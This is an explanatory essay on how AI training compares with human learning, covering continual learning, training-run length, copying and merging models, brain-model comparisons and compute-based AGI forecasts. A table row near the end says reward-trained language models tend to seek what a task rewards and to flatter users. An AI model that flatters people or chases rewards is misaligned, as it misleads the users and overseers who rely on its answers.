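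Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that the difference was one of degree. He thinks people learn at work mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which reinforcement learning could imitate. He also thinks AI systems are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each example, but are improving at both. A co-writer of the forecast *AI 2027* gave even odds for the end of 2028 instead of 2032, expecting AI to speed up the research. They imagined developers adding a new round of training every week, then every day.

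Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, questioned whether AI needs to keep learning after release. In February 2026 he told Patel that he heard few complaints about Claude Code being unfamiliar with a company's code. Patel suggested that coding is unusual because much of what a programmer needs is already written down. Amodei replied that a new programmer might still take six months to understand the code, while a model just reads it. He thought broad training and long prompts might be enough for AI that matches a "country of geniuses", and saw a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway.

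On the coding task in *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did about as well without experience as with it. That fits Amodei's account if the model could find what it needed by reading the code each time, but it would also happen if the model failed to learn anything useful from earlier work.

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, similarly called Patel's complaint "a systems problem rather than a learning problem". He expected AI to become useful for such tasks once it had better access to a person's files and past work. The game results support him to some extent, since Opus 5 averaged 53.8 in OpenCode and 62.3 in Claude Code with the same parameters.

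Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, holds a view much closer to Cannell's. In November 2025 he told Patel that a human is not an AGI, because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning for the rest. He imagined releasing a "superintelligent 15-year-old" that would learn to be a programmer or a doctor, and agreed with Patel that superintelligence could mean a mind able to learn every job rather than one that already knows them all. He also expected existing methods to "go some distance and then peter out", but gave no date. The rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores shows that they hadn't petered out a year later.

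Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas made the most optimistic forecast, that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. That has not happened so far. The commercial agents tested that autumn still depended on prompts and saved files. Patel was more cautious in December 2025. He expected AI companies to release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning, but thought reaching the human level might take another five to ten years. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, he still doubted that an AI limited to writing notes between sessions could do whole jobs as competently as people.

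In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he also argued that if the companies were close to a human-like learner, it would make little sense for them to pay for models to practice using web browsers and spreadsheets before release. But a company can sell a model with those skills right away, so it might well pay for the practice even if it expected a better learner soon.

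## How long training takes, and what copying a trained mind changes

A child takes more than 20 years to become a tax lawyer, partly because a brain runs at one speed and has one body to learn with. Software doesn't have these limits. The same computation might take centuries on one chip or days on thousands, so the amount of computation in an AI's education doesn't determine how long it takes. Once an AI has been trained as a tax lawyer, a company can also copy it.

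### Thirty years in 140 days

In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, Byrnes estimated how long existing computers would take to give a brain-sized learner 30 years of experience. Training AlphaStar took 14 days and about 10^23 FLOP. On Carlsmith's central estimate, a brain performs 10^24 FLOP in 30 years, so the chips that trained AlphaStar would need 140 days to do the same amount of computation. The learner would therefore go through its upbringing about 80 times faster than real time, and a year of childhood would take about four and a half days.

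This assumes that chips can divide up the work of a brain-like learner at least as well as they divided AlphaStar's. They might not, because neurons depend on signals from other neurons, so the chips simulating them would have to wait for messages from other chips. Byrnes cites a 2015 estimate by the research group AI Impacts, implying that the best supercomputers couldn't quite pass messages fast enough to run a brain in real time. If that were still true, the upbringing would take decades after all.

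Byrnes replied that most of the brain's connections are short, so if each of 400 chips handled a cube of brain 13.5 millimetres wide, most signals would stay on one chip. He estimated that traffic between chips would be about a thousandth of AI Impacts' total. He also argued that chips are about 10 million times faster than neurons, so engineers could be 100,000 times worse than the brain at dividing up the work and still do it 100 times faster. This argument is weaker, because a chip often spends most of its time fetching data from memory.

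Language models avoid much of the problem because their training takes fewer consecutive steps. At 100 steps a second, 30 years of brain activity is about 10^11 steps, each of which depends on the one before. The model in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) learned from 45 trillion tokens in about 450,000 updates. If each update passes forward and back through 100 layers, that makes about 10^8 consecutive steps, a thousandth as many. A transformer can process thousands of words of training text at once because the text already exists.

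### Why training runs last months

Epoch AI found that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but estimated that runs longer than about nine months don't pay. A developer who starts later can use better methods and chips. Epoch puts this progress at 3-fold a year for methods and 1.35-fold for chips, or about 4.05-fold together. If a run has to end on a fixed date, the value of starting it T years earlier is proportional to:

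T × 4.05^(−T)

This is highest when T is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. A two-year run ending on the same date would achieve less than half as much, and a 30-year run almost nothing. The formula is a little too strict, since Epoch thinks developers can add new chips during a run.

On this trend, the largest runs would reach the limit around 2027. Epoch's Sevilla and Edelman discussed three to six months as a reasonable length for a run, partly because a company needs time after pretraining to turn the model into a product. Byrnes's 140 days falls within that range.

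### Copies that learn side by side

To use thousands of chips at once, developers usually train many copies of the model together. *Tula* (2026) describes how each copy works through a different share of the data and the system combines the results. Suppose four copies calculate that a parameter should change by +3, +1, −1 and +5. The average is +2, so all four raise the parameter by 2 and remain identical.

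The *batch* is the data used for each update. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash used batches of 100.6 million tokens, so ten updates covered about as many tokens as a person hears and reads by age 30. GPT-3's batches were much smaller, with a final size of 3.2 million tokens according to *Towards joint scaling laws with optimal batch size schedules* (2026), and its training took roughly 94,000 updates. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* was trained on 110 times as much text as GPT-3 in only about four times as many updates.

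Larger batches eventually stop helping. Each page of text gives only a rough indication of how the parameters should change, and averaging over many pages makes it more accurate. Once the average is accurate enough, more pages add little. A common formula, from McCandlish and colleagues (2018), is:

updates needed = minimum updates × (1 + critical batch ÷ batch)

Suppose training takes at least 1,000 updates and the critical batch size is 1 million tokens. With batches of that size, training takes 2,000 updates and 2 billion tokens. Using ten times as many copies to process batches ten times larger reduces this to 1,100 updates, which saves less than half the time and takes 11 billion tokens.

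However, Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, found that the critical batch grows with the amount of training data and hardly at all with the size of the model. By their fit, training a model 100 times as large on 100 times as much text raises the critical batch about ninefold, so the number of updates grows only about elevenfold. Their largest model had 1.2 billion parameters, but the growth in batches since GPT-3 suggests that the pattern holds for larger models.

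Practice on graded exercises can also be done in parallel, up to a point. In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems until it scored at least 77 per cent on competition questions. They used the same chips each time and adjusted the learning rate to suit the batch size.

| Answers per update | Updates | Total answers | Hours |
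|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Increasing the batch size up to 8,192 answers per update did not raise the total number of answers the model needed. Beyond that size, it needed 60 per cent more. The true increase may be smaller, because the researchers tested the models only at intervals, and the last two had already passed the target by 2.6 and 1.0 points when tested. A company with enough chips might still prefer the last row, because it requires only six updates in sequence.

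The gain from parallel copies depends on having plenty of data to divide among them. The 100 million words a person encounters by age 13 are about 133 million tokens, not much more than a single DeepSeek batch. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* trained models on a fixed pool of a billion tokens, roughly what a person encounters by age 30, and reached a point where neither more time nor more chips improved the result. A machine that learned from as little data as a person does might therefore gain much less from parallel copies.

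Brain-like designs may have the further disadvantage of slower training. *Recurrence-Complete Frame-based Action Models* (2025) studied networks that, like brains, process events strictly in order. In one comparison, a network learned much more from 512 sequences of four steps than from 1,024 sequences of two steps, although both sets contained the same number of actions. If AGI needs to process events in order as brains do, training it could take longer than training a language model with the same number of FLOP.

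### Waiting for results

Running more copies of a model doesn't shorten the wait for an outcome. If a sales campaign takes a month, 8,192 copies can run 8,192 campaigns in that month. But a model that needs 15 successive rounds of practice will still take 15 months to train, and one that needs 120 will take ten years.

Byrnes considered an extreme case in which an AI had to spend tens of thousands of hours controlling a real robot. Thirty thousand hours is almost three and a half years without a break. He thought this highly unlikely to be necessary, because developers could use books, videos and virtual worlds, which computers can speed up, and add a little real practice at the end. People who grew up in the real world adapt quickly to virtual reality, and he expected the reverse to work too. Moving from virtual training to the real world this way is plausible for handling objects but less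 so for sales, because a simulated customer is only as realistic as its designers' understanding of customers.

In a June essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel expected progress to slow as tasks got longer, because an AI may have to work at a computer for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the task correctly. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) also said that training on longer tasks might lengthen training runs, though not soon.

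A slowdown has been hard to see. In *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?*, Goedecke suggests that companies may be wasting less computation, since one bug can ruin the efficiency of a training run. He also suggests that models got better at long tasks partly by learning not to give up. These are guesses, and he concedes that progress may have slowed unnoticed, because people find it hard to judge a model about as clever as they are. Training on short tasks may also carry over to long ones, in which case developers need fewer month-long exercises than Patel feared.

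### Why chips favour many agents over one fast one

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need* (2022), Cannell explained why he expected hardware to push developers towards many agents with a shared mind. A chip has to fetch a network's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. The best chips of 2022 could perform about 10^15 operations a second but fetch only about 10^12 bytes, so they could do about a thousand operations in the time it took to fetch one byte. An agent running alone uses each parameter about once per step, which leaves the arithmetic circuits idle most of the time. If a thousand agents have the same parameters, the chip can fetch each parameter once and use it a thousand times.

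Cannell assumed that a brain-sized network would fill about 10 terabytes, even at roughly one bit per synapse. A thousand chips could read the whole network 100 times a second, just enough to run one agent at the brain's speed. The agent would need about 10^16 operations a second, but the chips could perform 10^18, enough arithmetic for 100 agents. Cannell's own estimate was 100 to 1,000 agents at human speed or faster, but "only if they share the great majority of their RAM mind-state", meaning their skills, concepts and most of their memories. Each agent would also need perhaps 10 to 100 gigabytes for its current thoughts.

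Chips in 2026 still have this imbalance. imec's *What is your GPU* explains that memory speed, not arithmetic, almost always limits how fast a model generates text. Li and colleagues measured the effect when they had a model write four times as many answers on the same chips, which took only 1.74 times as long. In April 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope* featured a lecture by the head of the chip start-up MatX. His rule of thumb for the most economical number of sequences to process at once is:

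300 × (all parameters ÷ parameters in use)

For a model that uses an eighth of its parameters at each step, this gives 2,400. DeepSeek's larger V4 model uses about one in 33, which gives about 10,000. So Cannell was right about the economics, and one set of parameters now serves many conversations at once.

Cannell was less accurate about speed. He thought a large speed-up for a single brain-sized agent was unlikely, but the models of 2026 are much smaller than 10 terabytes. At four bits per parameter, a chip running DeepSeek's model must read about 25 gigabytes for each token. Even one chip with 2022 memory speed could do that 40 times a second, and dividing the model among several chips makes it faster still. Cannell assumed that people take in about five tokens a second, so a single agent can run at many times a human pace, although running it alone is an expensive way to use the chips.

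### Paying for one education

In Hanson's account of an economy of brain emulations, an employer pays once to train an emulation for a job, then copies it a million times. Trained AI models can also be copied without repeating the training, and this is perhaps the biggest difference between training an AI and sending a child to school.

Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and the company then runs a million copies for a year before replacing the model. Suppose educating a person costs $200,000 and the person works for 40 years.

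| | A million copies | A million people |
|---|---|---|
| Training, in total | $1 billion | $200 billion |
| Training, per worker | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Training another million | Nothing | $200 billion |
| Training, per worker per year of work | $1,000 | $5,000 |

The copies' advantage falls from 200-fold to fivefold once the calculation includes how long each worker lasts. Cannell thought exploratory training runs and researchers' salaries made up most of the cost of developing an advanced AI. If these costs raised the total to $5 billion, a million copies would no longer have an advantage, but ten million would.

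Copying a trained model's education is cheap, but running the copies is cheap only if they share hardware. Jack Clark, who writes the newsletter Import AI, quotes Patel's estimate that $250,000 a year would be 15 times the going rent for an H100 chip, which puts the rent at about $17,000 a year. Epoch AI reports that a running model needs a few dozen chips. At 30 chips, a copy working alone would cost about $500,000 a year, more than most lawyers earn. If 300 copies shared those chips, each would cost about $1,700 a year.

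Epoch also argues that copying gives AI increasing returns. In its model, output is proportional to I × T^c, where I is the computation for running copies, T is the computation for training, and c is about 1. Doubling both would roughly quadruple output, because the company could run twice as many copies and each would do about twice as much. A country that educates twice as many people in the same way gets only about twice as much work. Epoch cautions that the relationship holds only over a limited range, and that falling prices would reduce the gain.

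Copying also reduces the training resources used per copy. By Carlsmith's central estimate, training Grok 4 took 500 human lifetimes of computation. Spread over a million copies, that is five and a half days of a brain's computation for each. DeepSeek's 33 trillion training tokens would come to 33 million per copy, a quarter of what a 13-year-old has heard and read. A company can therefore make money from a model that needs thousands of times as much data as a person, so it has less reason to build one that learns as efficiently as a child.

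A million graduates, however, have a million different educations. If a model learned a tax rule incorrectly, every copy will make the same mistake.

### Merging what the copies learn

After release, copies start doing different work. Patel thought this would be a huge advantage once AI could learn on the job, because "these models can amalgamate their learnings across all their copies". One AI could then in effect learn every job at once.

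The computation might be manageable. If a million copies each take in 28,000 tokens a day, about as many as the human employee considered earlier, they will collect 28 billion tokens each day. Training DeepSeek's larger model once on one day's tokens would take about 8 × 10^21 FLOP, or about half an hour on ten thousand H100 chips at 40 per cent utilisation.

Combining what different copies learn is harder. Pretraining averages the copies' changes after every batch, so the copies stay identical. Copies that learn separately for months may end up with parameters that no longer work when averaged. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by a and then by b, and the right answer is six times the input. One copy learns a = 6 and b = 1, and another learns a = 1 and b = 6. Both are correct, but averaging them gives a = 3.5 and b = 3.5, which multiplies the input by 12.25. Averaging is safer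 when the copies have changed only a little since they were identical.

Developers could instead merge the records of what the copies did and train one model on all of them. Cannell compared this to sleep, when the brain retrains the cortex on the day's experiences. He imagined 100 clones of an agent living in 100 simulated worlds and learning almost 100 times as fast as one agent would. That estimate is probably too optimistic, because if all 100 clones run into the same problem on the same day, most of their experience is redundant. Very large training batches stop helping for the same reason.

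DeepSeek already merges its specialist models into one. But those specialists cover distinct subjects and can be scored clearly, whereas office workers often learn things that conflict. One firm may want its invoices paid on arrival, while another waits 30 days. A merged model has to learn which habit belongs to which firm, or it will serve one of them badly. Some lessons also have to stay separate, because a law firm won't want its client's secrets to reach the copy that works for the other side.

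In his reply to Patel, Greenblatt added that merging would be slower if learning from few examples needed a lot of computation. The brain uses about 10^15 FLOP per token, by the rough comparison made earlier. At that rate, the ten thousand chips would need 81 days to learn from one day of the copies' work.

Cannell also warned that agents sharing too much would become "an undesirable hivemind" and explore too few ways of thinking. A company could let its copies develop separately, but then each would need its own parameters, and the chips could no longer run hundreds of them for little more than the cost of one.

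## How closely trained models resemble human minds

In *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*, Cannell predicted that AGI would be "familiar and anthropomorphic", because deep learning was reverse-engineering the brain and the AI would grow up on human language and culture. Researchers can test this by comparing activity inside current models with recordings from people's brains, by comparing the models' choices and mistakes with people's, or by checking whether the same tasks are easy or hard for both. A model can resemble people in one of these ways but not the others. For example, a chess program trained on amateurs' games might make the same blunders as amateurs but be unable to do anything besides play chess.

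### How to compare a model with a brain

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns every word into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. These numbers, called *activations*, change with the text, while the model's parameters stay fixed.

To compare activations with a brain, researchers play a story to someone in a scanner and give the model the transcript. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of brain tissue, called voxels. Blood oxygen rises a few seconds after nearby neurons become active. For each voxel, the researchers fit an equation:

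predicted activity = w₁ × activation 1 + w₂ × activation 2 + …

Researchers fit the weights (w₁, w₂ and so on) to most of the recordings, then test the equation on the rest. If the prediction rises and falls with the recording, the activations contain information about whatever the voxel responds to.

In *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding*, Oota, Rowtula and colleagues (2026) used brain recordings from nine people listening to stories from the Moth Radio Hour. They fitted their equations to 3,737 brain images and tested them on another 291.

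Nobody can predict such a recording perfectly, because a person who hears the same story twice produces two different recordings. The scanner adds noise, and people's minds wander. *Explainable variance* is the part of the variation that comes from the story and not from noise. Oota and colleagues estimated a ceiling for each voxel from how well other people's recordings predict it, and scored the models like this:

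score = correlation between prediction and recording ÷ ceiling

If the correlation is 0.3 and the ceiling is 0.4, the score is 0.3 divided by 0.4, or 0.75. A model that scores 1 has reached the ceiling but may still leave most of the voxel's activity unexplained. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so at a ceiling of 0.4, a model with a perfect score explains only 16 per cent of the variation. The researchers included voxels with ceilings as low as 0.05, where a model with a perfect score explains 0.25 per cent.

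Early results were impressive. Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 language models with brain recordings, and the best models predicted nearly all the explainable variance in some of the recordings. Models that were better at predicting the next word also tended to match the brain better. Caucheteux and King (2022) compared models with brain recordings from 102 people and likewise found that the match depended mainly on how well a model predicted words from their context. They described the convergence as partial.

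Cannell took such results as evidence that the cortex and large networks learn much the same things, because both learn to predict what comes next. He wrote in 2022 that the match "generally increases with [artificial neural network] size and performance".

### Whether better models match the brain better

Oota and colleagues found that larger models predicted brain activity better only up to about 3 billion parameters. If models improve by becoming more like brains, the match should keep rising as they grow. In three families of models, those with 3 billion parameters predicted brain activity about as well as those with 7 to 14 billion. In the Qwen2.5 family, the 3-billion and 14-billion models had the same average score to three decimal places, and the 1.5-billion model scored 0.07 lower. When the researchers used models to reconstruct text from the brain recordings, 3 billion parameters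 were again enough.

The experiment may have hidden some of the larger models' advantages. Each model saw at most 20 words of context, so the ability to follow a plot over several pages couldn't help it. DeepSeek's larger V4 model is also more than 100 times the size of the largest model tested, so we don't know whether the match changes again at that scale.

*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a survey, reports conflicting results on whether larger models predict brain recordings better. One study found that each tenfold increase in model size improved prediction by about the same amount. When another compared trained models with untrained ones that had the same design and number of activations, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. A larger model has more activations, so the equation that predicts the recordings from them has more weights to adjust. It may therefore fit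 the recordings better even if the model hasn't learned anything more brain-like.

Oota and colleagues also damaged their models slightly by compressing them, either storing the parameters less precisely or deleting some of them. This made the models worse at grammar and at tracking how sentences relate to each other, but most compression methods hardly changed the match with the brain. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) tested models that were made to match brain recordings badly. It found that they were worse at language and concluded that a match with the brain is necessary for language skill.

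Both findings could be right if the brain recordings mostly reflect the general meaning of what a person hears. A model that lost some grammar could still capture that meaning and match the recordings, but a model that lost the meaning would be bad at language. A match with the brain would then be necessary for being good at language but far from sufficient.

Even a perfect prediction would not show that the model works as the brain does. You can use a quartz clock to predict where a pendulum clock's hands will be, though the two keep time by different means. fMRI is also poorly suited to telling mechanisms apart, since each voxel contains a great many neurons and people say several words in the time it takes to record one image. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) argues that there must be some correspondence between models and the brain's language areas,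 but not a one-to-one correspondence. For example, models also learn to predict where line breaks fall, which isn't part of ordinary human language skill.

The comparisons also leave out important parts of the brain. Oota and colleagues looked only at the cortex. Byrnes thinks innate drives come from the hypothalamus and brainstem, so even a perfect match in the cortex would tell us little about whether a model wants anything a person wants.

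### A model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur is a model built to behave like people. To train it, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, including 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. In a typical experiment, someone chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the text records each choice and its payout.

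The researchers started with Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They adapted it with the LoRA method described earlier, which added only 0.15 per cent more parameters. Training raised the probability the model gave to the choices people had made. The instructions and payoffs were in the prompt but didn't count toward the loss. Training took about five days on a single chip.

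The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing. They also tested Centaur on experiments that differed from those in its training data, and compared it with the original Llama and with models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table shows the typical (geometric mean) probability that each model gave to the choice a person made, calculated from the model's average loss.

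| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, same experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| A familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three slot machines, after training on other numbers | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logic questions, a subject left out of training | 19% | 15% | |

Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments in the first comparison. It did well on the new slot-machine game, where the psychologists' model, fitted to a game with two machines, was little better than guessing. Its predictions for logic questions were better than Llama's but still poor.

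Predicting a person's next choice is easier than playing a whole game like a person, so the researchers also had Centaur play some games by itself. In one with two slot machines, it averaged 54.1 points, against 52.8 for people, and it was about as willing as people to try the machine it knew less about. In another game, some people plan ahead and others repeat whatever choice earned a reward last time. Centaur's runs included both kinds of player and mixtures of the two, so it had learned to imitate a population rather than one person.

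Training on choices also made Centaur's activations somewhat better at predicting brain activity. The improvement was consistent when people were playing one of the games. When they were reading sentences, the correlation rose by 0.007, which is barely distinguishable from chance.

The original Llama's result may be the most interesting one for the claim that AI will resemble a human mind. Without any training on these experiments, it predicted people's choices almost as well as the specialised models did. It may have learned a good deal about how people choose from reading what they write. But each prompt also contained everything the person had done so far in the experiment, and the model could have relied on that instead. For example, if someone had picked the left machine nine times in a row, it could predict a tenth without knowing much about how people choose.

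Critics object to calling Centaur a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads towards a unified model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it proposes no mechanism for how people think. The same method could fit data from any source, human or not. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) examines whether copying behaviour implies sharing the mechanisms behind it.

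Binz and colleagues partly answered the point about non-human data. In one test, Centaur predicted the moves of either a person or an artificial player in simple economic games. It was right 64 per cent of the time about people and 35 per cent about the artificial player, and people in the original study had shown the same pattern. So the finished model is specific to people, but the critics are still right about the method, which would presumably have worked just as well on a large set of the artificial player's moves. Binz and colleagues themselves treat a theory of cognition as the next step. They also acknowledge that their data come mostly from Western, educated people, and only from experiments that can be presented as text.

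Centaur shows that developers can train a language model to imitate human decision-making fairly well at very little cost. It is weaker evidence that the models people use resemble humans, because a company selling a tax assistant has no reason to train it to make decisions like a participant in a psychology experiment.

### Human mistakes and human characters

Ordinary language models have picked up some human habits without any such training. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that as models get more capable, they tend to approach human performance on many reasoning tasks and to make similar errors. It cites a study by Dasgupta and colleagues of how much beliefs interfere with logic. For example, many people accept the argument that all flowers need water and roses need water, so roses are flowers. They accept it because the conclusion is true, but it doesn't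 follow, since dogs also need water and aren't flowers. Models were also more likely to make mistakes when the logic conflicted with what they had learned about the world.

Models may make the mistake because they copy it from people's writing, or because relying on background knowledge is such a useful shortcut that any good learner adopts it. Only the second explanation would support Cannell's view that brains and networks converge because they solve the same problem.

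The resemblance may also be weaker now. Developers have since trained models extensively on problems where a computer checks the answer, which penalises all mistakes, including humanlike ones. The resemblance was patchy even before that. Binz and colleagues point out that many language models didn't deliberately explore uncertain options as people do, and that Centaur did so only after its special training.

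Models resemble people most obviously in conversation. A pretrained model can continue a letter from a grieving widow or a rant by a football fan, because its training data contains many of both. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy calls it a "shape shifter". Later training makes one character, the helpful assistant, much more likely than the others. Viteri's *Nature < Nurture for AIs* mentions an online game in which 30 per cent of people couldn't tell after two minutes whether they were talking to a person. That is a short test, but today's models would probably do much better.

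Byrnes explained in the comments on Viteri's essay why a model that convincingly portrays a character may have little of that character's inner life. He imagined a machine that grows up in a loving family and learns only by predicting what it will see and hear. When the mother starts to ask how her child is, the machine finishes her question. It would say "I'm hungry" when it predicted that someone else was about to say it, never because it was hungry itself. Byrnes thought that if its designers added an internal hunger signal, the machine would soon learn to ignore the signal because it wouldn't help predict anything.

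That last step is too strong. If the signal usually came shortly before dinner, a good predictor would learn to use it as a clue that dinner was coming, but nothing in its training would make it want dinner. The objection also applies only to prediction, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting results. Those rewards are mostly for solving problems and giving answers people like, so they might produce something like an aim without producing anything like hunger.

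### An uneven set of abilities

Karpathy thinks language models are more "spiky/jagged" than animals, meaning that they can be excellent at one task and hopeless at another that looks easier. For example, earlier models often miscounted the letter r in "strawberry", although they could write a decent essay. He attributes this unevenness to the different pressures that shape animals and models. An animal has to cope with many kinds of problem because failing at any of them may kill it, but nothing comparable happens to a model that can't count letters. Models also miscount letters because they read text as tokens, so "strawberry" may reach them as one or two units with no visible letters.

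OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives figures for its own AI agents at work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) sets out the estimates for tasks that agents completed without human help:

| Work handed to the agents | Success rate | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Watching training runs for problems | 79% | August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25% | August to mid-October |
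| Tasks that would take a person two to four hours | 46% | October |
| Tasks that would take a person four to eight hours | 35% | October |

Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 points, while success rates on the two kinds of work differed by 54 points. So the time a person needs for a task is only a rough guide to whether an agent can do it.

This doesn't yet show that the agents' strengths and weaknesses differ from a person's. A human engineer would probably also find it easier to watch a training run than to write code for serving a model to millions of users. The published figures don't include human success rates for comparison. Researchers also chose which tasks to hand over, and may have given the agents harder problems in some areas than in others.

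In interviews reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI's researchers pointed to a different weakness, the agents' poor judgement about research, and complained of "AI slop". They said the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for pretraining that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that humans would keep their edge in ideas. If they are right, the agents' weakness may not last long.

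Some of trained models' failures look entirely human. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model and withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, a kind of mistake that mathematicians who prove new theorems also make.

The models' profile is least human in that they have broader knowledge than any person but are poor at retaining what they newly learn. No human illness or upbringing produces quite this combination. People with severe amnesia come closest, since they can keep their old knowledge while being unable to form new memories.

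### Animals, ghosts and emulations

In an October 2025 interview that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, Karpathy said that AI companies are building "ghosts or spirits" rather than animals, because the systems are fully digital and learn by imitating what people have put on the internet. He is wary of taking inspiration from the brain because animals were shaped by evolution, which is a very different process.

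He developed the contrast in *The space of minds*, where he gives most weight to what each kind of mind has to be good at. The first two columns below follow his account, and the third adds an emulation made by scanning an adult's brain.

| | Animal | Language model | Emulation of an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| What shaped it | Survival and reproduction | Predicting human text, then earning rewards and users' approval | Human evolution and one person's life |
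| Drives | Hunger, fear, play, status, bonds with others | Tendencies to look for what a task rewards and to flatter users | Those of the person scanned |
| Body | A living one | None | A simulated one, or signals that stand in for it |
| Continuity | One life, with constant learning | Starts each session from the same parameters | Remembers the person's life and carries on from there |

Karpathy admits that the contrast is muddled, since models absorb so much that people have made. A model's account of jealousy, for example, derives from what thousands of jealous people have written. Cannell would add that the human brain also gets much of its content from culture. But if the drives in the first column come largely from inborn circuits, as Byrnes argues, a model could read about them without having them.

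An emulation would preserve those circuits if the scan included the hypothalamus and brainstem and the model of each cell was good enough. An emulated person would still get hungry if someone also simulated the signals from a stomach, and could feel ashamed of a mistake without having read about other people's shame. The person would also keep memories that nobody wrote down, such as those of a childhood holiday.

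A person emulated from a brain scan would keep her limitations. If she didn't speak Korean before the scan, she still wouldn't afterward. She would be slow at long division, forget things, and probably get bored with tax work. A language model trained to sound like her would be a worse copy, though it might be much more useful to an employer.

Any comparison between emulations and language models is still hypothetical, because nobody has yet emulated even a fruit fly's brain. We can compare their designs but not their behaviour.

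Cannell's "baby emulation" would be more like an animal than today's models are. It would start with human-like drives and form its own memories as it learned, so all its knowledge would come from a single life. A language model instead starts by learning from text written by an enormous number of people. Karpathy thinks developers could and should make these models more animal-like over time. Better continual learning would let a model build up more experience of its own, but developers would still have to decide which drives to give it.

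## What brain-based estimates imply for when AI arrives and how fast it improves

Someone who thinks they know how much computation human-level AI would take can estimate when it will arrive from how fast developers' computing power is growing. Better algorithms bring the date forward, because they get the same ability out of fewer FLOP. Forecasters combine the two trends in *effective compute*, which is the computation developers can afford multiplied by the improvement in algorithms since some starting year. The wait is then:

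years = log(requirement ÷ largest training run so far) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

### A worked example

Suppose a forecaster in mid-2020 thinks human-level AI would take 10^34 FLOP to train with the methods of the time, a figure within the range Cotra got by scaling up artificial networks. Training GPT-3 had just taken 3 × 10^23 FLOP, about 3 × 10^10 times less. If training runs grow 3.6-fold a year and algorithms improve by 30 per cent a year, effective compute grows about 4.7-fold a year. Closing a gap of 10.5 orders of magnitude at 0.67 orders of magnitude a year takes 15.7 years, so human-level AI would arrive in 2036.

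The table shows how the date moves under other assumptions, with training runs still growing 3.6-fold a year.

| Requirement with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Algorithms improve 30% a year | 200% a year | 300% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 2034 | 2029 | 2028 |
| 10^34 | 2036 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 10^35 | 2037 | 2031 | 2030 |

A tenfold change in the computing requirement moves the forecast date by 10 to 18 months. A tenfold change in the rate of algorithmic progress, from 30 to 300 per cent a year, moves it by six or seven years, because the error compounds every year. So a tenfold error about the brain has little effect on the forecast. Choosing the wrong approach matters more, since one human lifetime (10^24 FLOP) and the 10^34 in the example differ by ten factors of ten, or about 9 to 15 years.

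Steady growth is also an assumption. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, which should soon stop getting longer. Growth would then fall from the recent fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster. The total computing power of AI chips sold is growing only 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI, and the compute used in training runs can't grow faster than that indefinitely.

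### Moravec's moving date

The roboticist Hans Moravec was one of the first people to forecast AI this way. As a student in the early 1970s, he worked under John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who thought existing computers were already fast enough and joked that the field was only missing a few Newtons and Einsteins. Moravec was trying to get a computer to see in three dimensions, and found the computer hopelessly slow. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) describes how his estimates changed afterwards.

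| When he made the estimate | Brain's operations per second | When computers would match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | In about ten years, with an effort like the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | | In about 20 years, in a supercomputer |
| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | By 2020 or 2030, for $10,000 |
| 1990s | 10^14 | By about 2030, for $1,000 |

He got the later figures by comparing the retina with computer programs that detect edges and motion, then scaling up to the whole brain, first by number of neurons and later by volume. His estimate of the computing power needed rose a hundredfold, but his predicted date moved by more than 40 years mostly because he changed his mind about who would pay. Nobody had funded an AI programme on the scale of Apollo, so he based the later date on when the hardware would become cheap.

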